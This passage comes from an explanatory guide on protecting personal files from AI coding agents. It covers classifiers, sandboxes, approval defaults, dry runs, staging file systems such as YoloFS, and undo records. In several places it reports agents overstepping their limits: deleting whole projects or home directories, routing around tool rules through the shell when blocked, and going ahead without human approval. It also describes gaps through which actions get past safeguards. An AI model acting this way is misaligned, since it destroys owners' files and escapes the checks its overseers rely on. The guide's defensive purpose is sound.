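Edits made with the built-in file tools inside the project skip the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control. Most household folders have no version control, so an agent could overwrite a letter there without a person or a model checking the change. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 128 ambiguous server and software management tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.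 The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use, but file edits skip the classifier in everyday use too.

Codex has a similar reviewer, called auto-review, which checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

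According to Vaughan, in April 2026 an agent rewriting a program in another language decided the new version was complete enough to clean up. The reviewer then approved a command that deleted the whole project. To judge that command, the reviewer needed to know whether the rewrite was finished. Changes to the reviewer can also make it less reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI had to reverse a Codex update that had changed the reviewer's instructions.

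### Command filters

A filter compares a command with patterns, then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user. It treats the same text the same way every time, whereas a person can tire and a model's decisions can vary. This makes it useful against familiar mistakes, such as a plainly written command to delete the home directory.

The harm comes from a command's effect, however, and different commands can have the same effect. A filter that allowed `mv` would have let through all the renames that destroyed the 883 photographs.

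A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish the job without intending to evade a safeguard. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to bypass the rules for the built-in tools.

Adding more rules doesn't solve this. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 120 in Codex and 122 in GitHub Copilot for VS Code. Copilot's filter is 5,600 lines of code. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the harness can refuse any command that isn't on the list. But the list has to be narrow. Permission to run Python, for example, covers anything a Python program can do, so Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode.

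### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a command can access, and the same limits apply to every program the command starts. Codex's default sandbox lets commands write only to the project and temporary folders, so it would have stopped GPT-5.6 from deleting home directories. Vaughan notes that none of the deletions reported that July happened inside this sandbox.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. This is a serious weakness when an agent is tidying up files, because the agent needs write access to the files at risk. A sandbox around Downloads stops a faulty command from deleting anything in Documents, but the command can still empty Downloads. If the owner starts the agent in the home directory, the sandbox includes nearly all their files.

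Sandboxes also block legitimate work. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, they blocked test suites, program builds and access to the graphics processor. Harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. YoloFS, the researchers' experimental file system, instead lets the user adjust the limits during the run.

Claude Code's sandbox has further gaps, according to Anthropic:

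- It covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules instead.
- If it can't start, for instance because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. The owner can set Claude Code to exit instead.
- A rule that allows a command also allows Claude to retry it outside the sandbox without a prompt. A strict setting turns these retries off.

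Anyone setting up an unattended run should therefore turn on both settings and check that the sandbox blocks a harmless test write outside its limits.

### Defaults in the main harnesses

The harnesses differ in what they allow before the owner changes any settings. The two middle columns cover edits with the built-in tools:

| Harness | Edits inside the project | Edits outside it | Sandbox for shell commands |
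|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allowed, except for some protected files | Classifier reviews them | Off, and unavailable on native Windows |
| Codex | Allowed | Asks the user | On, with exceptions by approval |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On, with exceptions by approval |
| Gemini CLI | Asks the user | Refused | Off |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks the user | Refused | Off |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks the user | None |

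The rows for Claude Code and Codex follow their makers' documentation. The others come from Zhong and colleagues' comparison, so newer versions may differ.

Codex treats many household folders more cautiously than the table suggests, because it recommends read-only access when it starts in a folder without version control, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenClaw is much more permissive. By default, it runs commands on the owner's computer without asking, according to the April 2026 version of its *Exec approvals*.

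### When nobody is there to approve

In an unattended run, the harness needs a rule for actions that would normally require approval. Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in manual mode by default and refuse such actions unless the owner has allowed them in advance. In an interactive auto-mode session, Claude Code prompts before deleting a critical location, such as the home directory, and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it refuses further such deletions immediately. Codex doesn't run an action that needs approval if the automatic reviewer fails or times out.

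OpenClaw lets the owner choose what happens when it needs approval and can't reach anyone. It can block the command, allow only listed commands, or allow everything. The April documentation lists "allow everything" as the default, but in the June version OpenClaw blocks the command if the owner hasn't chosen. Setting this explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

Suppose an agent tidies the Downloads folder at 02:00 every night. One night it wants to sort 250 documents into subfolders, delete 100 old installers and empty a cache elsewhere on the disk. The owner could apply any of four rules:

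| Rule | Result by morning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if nobody answers | Only work approved in advance is done | The job may achieve very little |
| Queue requests for the morning | The owner finds a list of proposed changes | The owner may approve it without reading |
| Allow only reversible actions | The documents are sorted and the installers are in a holding folder | The installers still take up space |
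| Use a separate account that can write only to Downloads | The documents are sorted, the installers are gone and the cache is untouched | A mistake could still empty Downloads |

Refusing is the simplest rule, but the harness has to enforce it. An automated message to the agent isn't enough, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The agent would also spend 3 hours and 20 minutes waiting if it asked about each installer separately and every prompt lasted two minutes.

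Queuing changes for approval works better if the owner gets one short plan, grouped by type of change, instead of 350 separate requests. Because the disk may change before the owner approves, the queue should record each file's full path and hash, and the program that carries out the changes should skip any file that no longer matches.

**Allowing only reversible actions** requires tools that can't take irreversible ones, such as a tool that moves a file to a subfolder or the holding folder and never overwrites an existing file. If the agent also has unrestricted shell access, it can bypass this limit.

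**A separate account** is limited by the operating system's ordinary permissions, which apply to the built-in tools as well as the shell. But on Linux and macOS, permission to delete a file normally comes from write access to its folder, so marking the documents read-only won't stop an account that can write to Downloads from deleting them. An account that can only read the folder can't delete them, but it can still write a list of proposed changes elsewhere.

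The owner could also leave the job to auto mode, at some risk. Suppose the agent attempts one unwanted deletion every 50 nights, or about seven a year. If the classifier misses 17% of them, slightly more than one a year gets through.

Combining the four rules is safer:

1. The agent runs under its own account, which can read Downloads but can write only to a separate folder for its plans.
2. It writes a plan that gives each file's path, hash and proposed destination.
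3. A short script, which the agent can't edit, runs under the owner's account. It checks the paths and hashes, then moves files within Downloads, up to a fixed number and without replacing anything.
4. The script puts the installers in the holding folder and refuses every other kind of change.
5. Requests to empty the holding folder or the cache wait for the owner.

By morning the documents are sorted, and the owner has two decisions to make instead of 350. A tax return that the agent mistook for an installer is still in the holding folder. The script could still move a file another program needs, such as a download in progress, so it should also skip anything changed in the past day.

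## Dry runs and staged changes

In the Downloads example, the agent writes a plan and a separate script carries it out. That helps only if the plan matches what will happen. In a dry run, a program lists the changes it would make without making them, so the agent or the owner can check them. With staging, the command runs, but its changes stay in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them.

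### What the preview options report

Several common tools have a dry-run option:

| Tool | Option | What it lists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsync, which copies and synchronises folders | `-n`, best with `-i` | Each file it would copy or delete, with a code for the reason | The full destination path |
| robocopy, the Windows equivalent | `/l` | Each file it would copy or delete | Skipped files, unless the user adds `/v`, and full paths, unless the user adds `/fp` |
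| PowerShell's `Remove-Item` | `-WhatIf` | The operation and the full path | The files inside a folder it would delete |
| `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track | `-n` | Each file or folder it would remove | The files inside an untracked folder |

A preview is most useful before a command that makes one folder match another. robocopy's `/mir` option deletes anything in the destination that isn't in the source, according to Microsoft's *robocopy*. If an agent backing up photos swaps the two paths and the backup drive is empty, the command deletes the owner's whole photo folder. With `/l` added, the command only lists the photos it would delete.

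rsync's `--delete` option carries the same risk, and its manual, *rsync(1)*, recommends a dry run first. The list from `-i` should be identical in the preview and the real run, "barring intentional trickery and system call failures", and the developers treat any other difference as a bug. The totals for bytes sent are too small in a preview, however, because rsync doesn't send the data. An agent shouldn't use them to judge how big a job is.

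One rsync user wanted a dry run to show where every file would go, and Montagnac (2018), in *Add a --dry-run way to show destination for each item*, suggested a custom output format. Another user kept mistaking dry runs for real ones. Korb (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, pointed out that with `-v` the last line of a dry run's output ends in "(DRY RUN)". An agent could make the same mistake after previewing a copy to an external drive, and then delete the originals without having copied them.

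The preview also has to use the same options as the real command. According to Git's manual, `git clean` normally deletes nothing without `-f`, and with `-x` it removes files that the owner told Git to ignore. These files often contain passwords and local settings. If an agent previews with `git clean -n` and then runs `git clean -fx`, it deletes ignored files that weren't in the preview.

### Where the preview and the real run differ

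The standard `rm` and `mv` commands have no dry run. People often improvise one by putting `echo` in front, which prints the command instead of running it. This catches an unset variable, because `echo rm -rf "$CACHE"/*` prints a list of system folders when `CACHE` is unset. It doesn't catch missing quotation marks, because `echo` prints the same line for `rm -rf "/home/ana/Old Photos"` and `rm -rf /home/ana/Old Photos`, which delete different things.

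An improvised preview can cause damage. Running `echo sort names.txt > names.txt` to preview the sort replaces the list of names with the words "sort names.txt", because the shell still writes the output to the file.

A preview may also run different code from the real command. PowerShell's `-WhatIf` works only where a command's developer has written a check before each change. Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* that when a function in one script module (a package of PowerShell functions) calls a function in another, the second doesn't inherit the `-WhatIf` setting. A preview that uses both modules can therefore delete files, even if each module passes its own tests. Marquette calls this very dangerous and advises passing the setting on explicitly.

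When an agent writes its own script, it also writes the dry run, which may handle links differently from the actual deletion.

Previews that check one file at a time miss collisions within a batch. With the 883 photographs, a script that checked before each move whether `new_.jpg` already existed would have found no conflicts during a preview, because no file had moved yet. A person reading the list would have seen the same destination on every line.

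Other problems, such as a full disk or a file locked by another program, appear only during the real run. By default, robocopy retries a failed copy a million times and waits 30 seconds between attempts, so one locked file could hold up an unattended run for about 347 days, even if the preview looked normal.

Files can change after the preview. Sysax, a software vendor, advises running the real command promptly, from the same account. rsync guards against one such case. Its `--remove-source-files` option deletes each original after copying it, but since version 3.1.0 it keeps the original and reports an error if the file's size or modification time has changed in the meantime.

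### A manifest of five moves

A manifest, such as the agent's plan in the Downloads example, extends that safeguard to a whole batch. It lists each file's source, destination, size and hash for the script to recheck. A program should fill in the sizes and hashes, because a model can miscopy them.

Suppose an agent prepares these five moves at 22:00, and the script runs at 02:00. The hashes show only their first four characters:

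| | Source in Downloads | Destination | Size in bytes | Hash | Result at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scan_014.pdf` | `Tax/2025-return.pdf` | 412,300 | `9c1e` | Moved |
| 2 | `invoice.pdf` | `Bills/invoice.pdf` | 88,120 | `41d7` | Held: same destination as 3 |
| 3 | `invoice (1).pdf` | `Bills/invoice.pdf` | 90,455 | `e02b` | Held: same destination as 2 |
| 4 | `meter.csv` | `House/meter.csv` | 2,318 | `7aa0` | Held: hash is now `b614` |
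| 5 | `boiler.pdf` | `House/boiler.pdf` | 1,204,512 | `c35f` | Moved |

The script can find the collision between moves 2 and 3 from the manifest alone, before it touches any file. It holds both moves, because if it made the first and skipped the second, the uncorrected invoice might end up in `Bills` under the proper name while the corrected one stayed in Downloads.

At 23:15 the owner corrected one digit in `meter.csv`. The size is still 2,318 bytes, so only the hash (or the modification time, if the program that saved the file updated it) reveals the change. The check is stricter than necessary here, because moving the file within one disk would have kept the correction. It matters far more before a deletion, because the owner may have added something worth keeping since the agent judged the contents to be junk.

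The script should still move each file with an option that prevents overwriting, in case a file appears at the destination between the check and the move. Hashing large collections takes time. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing 100 gigabytes at 22:00 and again at 02:00 takes a total of just under seven minutes.

A manifest works for moves, copies and deletions, which a script can list in advance. An agent can't write one for an installer or a program it has never run, because it can't predict which files the program will change. To get that list, it has to run the program somewhere the changes don't yet affect the real files.

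### OverlayFS

Linux already has a way to do this. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes OverlayFS, which combines two folder trees into one view. The lower tree holds the existing files, and OverlayFS never changes it. The upper tree starts out empty and collects the changes:

- When a program opens an existing file for writing, OverlayFS first copies the whole file to the upper tree. The program then changes the copy.
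- When a program deletes an existing file, OverlayFS puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree. The file disappears from the combined view but stays in the lower tree.

The owner can discard an agent's work by deleting the upper tree. Accepting it takes more care, because the upper tree records each deletion as a whiteout. A script that only copies the upper tree over the original files will not delete anything, so it must also recognise each whiteout and delete the matching file.

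OverlayFS is poorly suited to tidying, which consists largely of renaming. By default, it treats renaming an existing folder as a move between disks, so `mv` copies everything in the folder. Renaming a 40-gigabyte folder of home videos would write 40 gigabytes to the upper tree. An optional feature avoids this for folders, but Zhong and colleagues note that renaming a single file still copies it.

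OverlayFS also requires the lower tree to stay unchanged while the combined view is in use. If it changes, the behaviour is undefined, though Brown rules out a crash. On a personal computer, saving an open document or syncing with Dropbox can change files at any moment.

### NaSh and the inverse overlay

*NaSh*, the shell that Gyawali and colleagues propose, could give each command a separate overlay. After a command that should only read files, such as a search, the shell would discard the overlay and any temporary files. But the researchers see two problems with using overlays for other commands. Other programs can't see an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and the user can't undo them after that. The layers also pile up, and the system may have to search all of them to find a file.

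They therefore propose an inverse overlay. The command changes the real files immediately, and the shell saves the old versions in a layer. The shell discards the old versions if the user accepts the changes and restores them if the user undoes the command. The user can undo one command without undoing later ones, restore selected files, and put off the decision as long as the disk has room. When space runs short, the shell could discard the oldest layers.

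Undoing an early command can conflict with later work. If command x changed a file and command y changed it again, restoring the version from before x would erase y's change. Gyawali and colleagues suggest numbering every version of a file so that the shell can detect this conflict and prompt the user. Conflicts between programs are harder to detect. If x installed a software package and y installed another that depends on it, undoing x breaks the second package even though no file changed twice.

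The two kinds of overlay suit different situations. With an ordinary overlay, a mistaken deletion doesn't reach the synchronisation service or the owner's other devices until someone accepts it. With an inverse overlay, the service can remove the file from the owner's phone within seconds, but the owner can open the newly sorted folder straight away and notice a mistake by using it, which may be more reliable than reading a list.

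Gyawali and colleagues describe a design and report no tests of it.

### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, keeps the real files unchanged, as an ordinary overlay does, but avoids copying on a rename. It covers the whole Linux file system instead of one project folder, and works with Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. It has three main parts:

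- **The file store** is a folder of numbered files that holds the contents of everything the agent has created or changed.
- **The override tree** records where each changed path now leads: to a numbered file in the store, to a real file or folder in its original place, or to nothing. Paths that aren't in the tree lead to the real files as usual.
- **The journal** is a list of every change to the override tree, in order. YoloFS adds to it and never rewrites it during a session.

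The following example is based on one in the paper, with household names. The folder `letters` contains `draft.txt`, `final.txt` and `addresses.txt`.

| Agent's action | New entries in the override tree |
|---|---|
| Empties `letters/draft.txt` and writes a new letter | `letters/draft.txt` leads to stored file 1 |
| Deletes `letters/final.txt` | `letters/final.txt` leads to nothing |
| Renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt` | `letters/final.txt` leads to stored file 1, and `letters/draft.txt` leads to nothing |
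| Creates a folder called `archive` | `archive` leads to stored item 2, an empty folder |
| Moves `letters` to `archive/2025` | `archive/2025` leads to the real folder `letters`, and `letters` leads to nothing |

The agent now sees a folder `archive/2025` that contains `addresses.txt` and `final.txt`, which holds the new letter. On the real disk, `letters` still holds the three original files. YoloFS never copied `addresses.txt`, and it wouldn't have copied a 40-gigabyte video in its place either.

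When the owner asks for a review, YoloFS works out the net result from the journal. It reports that `letters` has moved to `archive/2025`, that `draft.txt` is gone and that `final.txt` has changed. The owner can then commit the changes to the real disk, discard them or leave them staged. The agent can't commit or discard them.

The net result can be misleading. The agent deleted the old final letter and put a different one in its place, but the review lists the file as modified, as it would if the agent had corrected a comma. Although staging makes the overwrite visible, an owner who commits without comparing the contents still loses the old letter.

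### Snapshots and travel

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command changes a file that was already in the store, YoloFS writes the new version to another numbered file and keeps the old one. The agent then receives a list of the files that the last command created, changed or deleted. After the script that emptied the options-data mirror, such a list would have included 48,218 files in the live project, all of them still intact on the real disk. (That accident happened on Windows, and YoloFS runs only on Linux.)

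If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the override tree from the journal entries that led to that snapshot and adds a marker recording the return. It keeps the abandoned entries, so the owner can later see what the agent tried, and the agent can return to the abandoned state if going back was a mistake. Going back affects only the agent's staged work, whereas rolling back an ordinary disk snapshot can also discard the owner's unrelated changes.

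Staging changes this way slows work only slightly. In the researchers' tests, YoloFS read and wrote a one-gigabyte staged file at within about 2% of the speed of Ext4, the ordinary Linux file system beneath it. YoloFS also handled hundreds of snapshots, while OverlayFS couldn't go beyond about 50. On a realistic programming job, YoloFS matched Ext4's speed until the end, when it needed another 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

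### Permission by path

Staging can't undo a program having read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. The owner gives a path one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading but ask before writing, allow reading only, ask every time, or deny everything. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it, except where a more specific rule takes precedence. For example, an owner could allow everything in Downloads, make Documents read-only and deny access to the folder of login keys.

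Unlike a command filter, the rule applies no matter which command accesses the file. Landlock, the Linux feature behind Codex's sandbox, is less flexible. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, it can't deny access to a folder inside one it allows, and it can't loosen a program's limits while the program is running.

When a command reaches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the owner the exact file and whether the access is a read or a write. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access. By default it asks before allowing access to anything in the home directory, so an unattended clean-up there will do very little unless the owner sets the rules beforehand.

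### Hidden damage in eleven tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent that sees the effects of its commands will undo the bad ones. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted source files. In some tasks the agent could read the script in advance. In others, several scripts called one another, or the command was a compiled program with no source code. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to notice. The agent was not specifically told to look for it.

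| Harness and model | Damaged the real files | Asked the user first | Didn't run the command | Files protected by staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash preview | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

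Newer models have superseded all of these. Codex asked every time because its sandbox blocked the command, not because it had found the damage. Its approval prompt showed the command but not the hidden effect, so a user could easily have approved it.

With YoloFS, the agent undid the damage by itself in eight of the 11 tasks. After the code checker ran, it noticed two deleted files, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and travelled back. In the other three it kept the damage, though the user could still have rejected it:

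- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion and treated it as a normal part of deployment.
- An installer replaced two settings files with default values, which the agent considered "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
- A program for repairing settings reset two of them, and the agent took the changes for the repairs it had asked for.

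In each case the agent had the list of changes and accepted it because the damage looked like part of the job. Hiding the code made no obvious difference, since the agent corrected itself in two of the three tasks with a readable script and in two of the three with compiled programs. It seems to have corrected itself when the result didn't fit the command, such as when a code checker deletes a file.

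This result is discouraging for clean-ups, where a deletion always fits the command. An agent that sees "deleted `will-2019.pdf`" after clearing out old files has no mismatch to notice. Eight successes in only 11 tasks are also compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 94%, and newer models may do better.

### Fewer prompts on routine work

The second test measured how often the agent needed the user's approval. Each of its 112 tasks was a single operation, such as copying, moving or deleting a file, performed inside the project folder, outside it or through a symbolic link. The test program always chose "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

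| Harness | Tasks completed correctly | Prompts per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

With the same models as before, YoloFS halved the number of permission prompts from Claude Code without making it less successful. Almost all of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS requires no prompts.

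The count covers permission requests during the task but not the final review. If the owner reviews the changes once after every n tasks, the total is 0.4 + 1/n interactions per task, so YoloFS interrupts the owner less than Claude Code, at 0.9, only when each review covers at least three tasks. The comparison is also out of date, because Claude Code now starts in auto mode and prompts much less often than the tested version.

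### What staging can't hold back

YoloFS stages changes to files on the computer, but an agent can do much else:

- **Network calls.** If the agent deletes a photograph through a cloud service's website, the photograph is gone from the service whatever the owner decides about the staged files.
- **Messages.** An agent that emails relatives to announce the new folder can't take the email back if the owner then rejects the folder.
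- **Running services.** Suppose an agent edits a database's settings and restarts it. The edit is staged, but the service manager runs outside the staged view, so the real database restarts with its old settings. The agent may conclude that its edit was wrong and try something riskier. (A restart is also hard to rehearse for the reasons given earlier.)
- **Secrets.** Once a password has reached the model, discarding the staged changes doesn't remove it from the company's servers.

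Gyawali and colleagues would block network access and contact with other running programs unless the user permits them. To ask fewer questions, their shell would postpone a network call, continue any work that doesn't depend on it, and ask about all the postponed calls together. They estimate that this would reduce four prompts to one in a sample data-analysis script. In the longer term, they want online services to offer an undo function for each action, along with the deadline for using it.

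Staging a deletion, like moving a file to a holding folder, frees no disk space. An agent that has to free ten gigabytes and checks the disk after each deletion will find almost no change and may keep deleting. It should add up the sizes of the files staged for deletion.

Staging also makes it more likely that the agent's changes will overwrite the owner's own edits, because hours can pass between the agent's edit and the commit. Zhong and colleagues leave merging work from different sessions to other systems. A staging tool could record the real file's hash at the agent's first edit and refuse to commit if the file has changed since then.

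### When nobody reads the review

If nobody reviews the staged changes, the files are safe but the job isn't done. In the morning the owner finds Downloads as messy as before, because only the agent can see the sorted version. The next night's run either starts from the old state and repeats the work, or adds more changes to those already awaiting approval.

Discarding old staged changes is a safer default than committing them automatically after a day. If they are discarded, the agent has to run again. An automatic commit could lose a file, and the day's delay would prevent that only if the owner looked in time.

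Approval fatigue is a danger here too, because staging offers no protection if the owner approves every change unread. If one of the 350 changes in the Downloads example is a mistaken deletion and the owner reads 20 lines at random, the chance of seeing it is 20/350, or about 6%. If the review lists deletions separately, with the unusual ones first, a lone PDF among 99 installers appears on the top line.

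The owner can also split the work into two sessions, one for sorting and one for deleting. The owner can apply the sorting session once a quick review shows that no file has replaced another. The deletions can stay staged until the owner has time to read them, and the only drawback of waiting is that the files still take up disk space.

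## Undo records, snapshots and backups

Once a change has reached the real files, the owner can reverse it only from a copy of the earlier state. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of users couldn't get everything back. Six kinds of copy may exist, listed here from nearest to farthest:

| Copy | What it can bring back | What it misses | Can the agent destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
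| Recycle bin or holding folder | Files moved there instead of erased | Overwritten files, and files erased with `rm` | Yes, by emptying it |
| The harness's undo record | Edits by the built-in tools, and in some harnesses the effects of shell commands | Files outside the project | Often, because it usually sits in the home directory |
| Version control | Every committed version | Files that nobody committed | Yes, if the history is only on this computer |
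| Disk snapshot | Every file on the disk at one moment | Later changes, and a failed disk | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Cloud file versions | Deleted and changed files in the synchronised folder | Everything outside that folder | Only through the service's website or programming interface |
| Separate backup | Whatever the owner chose to include | Changes since the last backup | Only if it can write to the backup |

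### Recycle bins and holding folders

An agent that moves files to the recycle bin on Monday may empty it on Friday to free space, because the bin is an obvious place to clean up. Windows also removes the oldest items when the bin reaches its size limit.

Unlike the bin, an ordinary holding folder doesn't record where each file came from. If an agent moves 100 files into `To_Delete`, the owner may not know where to put them back, and the folder can't hold two files with the same name. Recreating the original folders inside the holding folder solves both problems. For example, `Documents/Tax/return.pdf` becomes `To_Delete/Documents/Tax/return.pdf`.

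### Two undo records in OpenDev

OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, keeps two undo records. The first, an operation log, records the operation, the path, the time and the file's previous contents whenever the agent creates, changes or deletes a file with a built-in tool. The undo command reverses the latest entry by deleting a new file, restoring a changed one or recreating a deleted one.

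OpenDev's undo command works from a list in memory that holds 50 operations and drops the oldest first. Bui reports that users rarely need to go back more than about a dozen operations. That is plausible for a programmer who notices a fault within minutes, but if an overnight run changed 350 files, the list would cover only the last 50 changes. OpenDev also writes the log to disk, so the earlier contents may still exist there, but somebody would have to extract them by hand. If the write to disk fails, the agent keeps running.

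The operation log can't record what a shell command does. OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow Git repository, a hidden store of file versions separate from any history the owner keeps:

1. At each step that changes files, OpenDev adds the project's files to the store and notes a hash that identifies their combined state.
2. When the user asks for an undo, it compares the current files with the recorded state.
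3. It copies back the recorded version of every file that differs.

This works whichever program made the change, but it has several gaps:

- It skips files that the project tells Git to ignore.
- A scheduled clean-up can remove recorded states after seven days.
- The store is in the home directory, so a command that wipes the home directory destroys the files and the undo record together.
- The comparison doesn't separate the agent's changes from the owner's, so an undo could overwrite something the owner typed in the meantime.

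Git also stores the full contents of every new file, so a shadow repository for 40 gigabytes of home videos would need roughly another 40 gigabytes of disk space.

### L3M's grades of reversibility

A harness can also use reversibility to decide which actions need a review. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness from Amazon that grades each tool by how much of its effect the harness can undo:

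| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Jail | The tool only reads, so there is nothing to undo |
| Tame | The harness can restore what was there before |
| Feral | The harness can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the effect |
| Wild | The harness can't undo the effect |

A tool with several effects gets the grade of its least reversible effect. L3M does not start if a developer declares a tool more reversible than its effects allow.

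The agent can use tame tools without asking. A second model reviews each wild call. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree, a person decides. In an unattended session, L3M rejects the disputed call by default. Shell commands are wild, so the reviewer often has reason to suggest a file tool that does the same job.

L3M also treats a tool as tame if the owner has limited its reach in advance, so a tame tool's actions aren't always reversible. For example, sending files to an approved server is tame, although the transfer can't be undone.

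Before a file tool writes to a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git's object store. At the end of each turn, it groups these saves into one commit, and rewinding to an earlier turn restores every file the tools have changed since. A computer-checked proof shows that a saved file is restored byte for byte, provided Git's store returns the same data that was saved. In the proof's model of a write, the undo does not run if the file no longer contains the agent's version, which would protect the owner's later edits.

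The saved contents last only until Git's garbage collection removes them. The undo also can't reverse a web request or a shell command that has already run.

### What Claude Code and Codex can undo

Claude Code's undo can't reverse the deletions, moves and renames in a typical clean-up, because the agent makes those changes through the shell. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints track only edits made with its file-editing tools. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limit for agents that developers build with Anthropic's development kit.

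Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts, and rewinding skips files that are symbolic or hard links. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, so if an overnight run starts from one prompt, the owner can return only to the beginning. It keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

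Codex's support for undo is less clear. *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's source code, includes a change from September 2025 that saves the project in a hidden Git commit so that Codex can restore it later. Another change, *chore: un-ship undo*, removed the undo command from the menu. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* that the command had caused more problems than it solved.

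In April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed undo as "stable; off by default" without defining what it covers. That summer, users in the OpenAI forum thread */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex* were still asking for the /undo command to be restored. Another forum post, *Granular change review using Git in Codex*, mentions an Undo button that typically reverts a whole task. None of these sources establishes that Codex can undo a shell command, so it is safer to assume that it can't until a test on worthless files shows otherwise.

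Other harnesses vary:

- Cline, a programming agent, saves the files to a shadow repository after every tool call, including shell commands.
- Bob, from IBM, saves a checkpoint when a task begins and before it modifies a file, but not automatically before it runs a command.
- GitHub's Copilot CLI saves the workspace at each prompt, but only in a Git repository with at least one commit. That rules out most household folders.

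### The cost of recording every step

Recording the effects of shell commands needn't slow an agent down much. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, this added about 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for conventional full snapshots. On a set of server-management tasks, it added under 3%, compared with 59%. Most of the nine tasks changed few files, so rewriting a large photo collection could slow the agent down more.

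An agent can also use such a record itself. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the workspace files and the agent's conversation before each model decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it returns to an earlier point it chooses, keeping a short note of what it learned. In tests on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and a smaller version, agents with this option completed more tasks than agents that carried on, started again or had a second model review each action.

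As with YoloFS, this helps only if the agent notices the problem, and it can't undo network requests.

Few research systems offer anything similar. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that only 27, about 6%, provide any form of rollback, which they call the rarest capability. The survey covers everything an agent stores, including its memories and permissions, so some of the 27 may not restore a user's files.

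### When the undo does the damage

An undo can destroy files too. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes clicking "Restore" on an earlier message. The confirmation window listed under "Delete" files that the agent had touched in later turns, and confirming removed them. Deletion is correct for files created after that message, but the user expected files that already existed to return to their earlier contents. A harness can make either kind of deletion recoverable by saving the current state before restoring an earlier one.

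Undo procedures written by a model also need testing. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model 600 tasks that involved changing its own harness and had it write an undo procedure for each change. The change worked in 478 tasks, but in 197 of those (41%), the undo procedure did not reliably restore the earlier state from a range of starting conditions.

Undoing a change requires a record of the earlier state. If a change raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new settings contain only the 60, so the 30 must have been saved beforehand. In tests, the undo system often also lacked operations for the kind of change that needed reversing. A solver with access to the earlier state could repair only 48 of the 197 failures with the original undo operations, which didn't cover files. It could repair 191 after the researchers added operations for files and other parts of the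 harness. The tests used settings and tools rather than household documents, but Claude Code's checkpoints have a similar gap for changes made through the shell.

### Version control

Git can restore any committed version of a file, even if an agent later overwrote it. Vaughan recommends committing before and after each session and keeping the agent's work on a separate branch (a parallel line of versions). Neither practice protects files that Git ignores.

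One of Vaughan's recipes also carries a risk. It sets aside the owner's uncommitted work, runs Codex and, if the result is bad, runs these commands:

```
git checkout -- .
git clean -fd
git stash pop
```

The second command deletes files that Git doesn't track, and the third restores the work that the owner set aside. If the owner created a file while Codex was running, the second command deletes it and the third can't restore it. Running `git clean -nd` first would list that file among those to be deleted.

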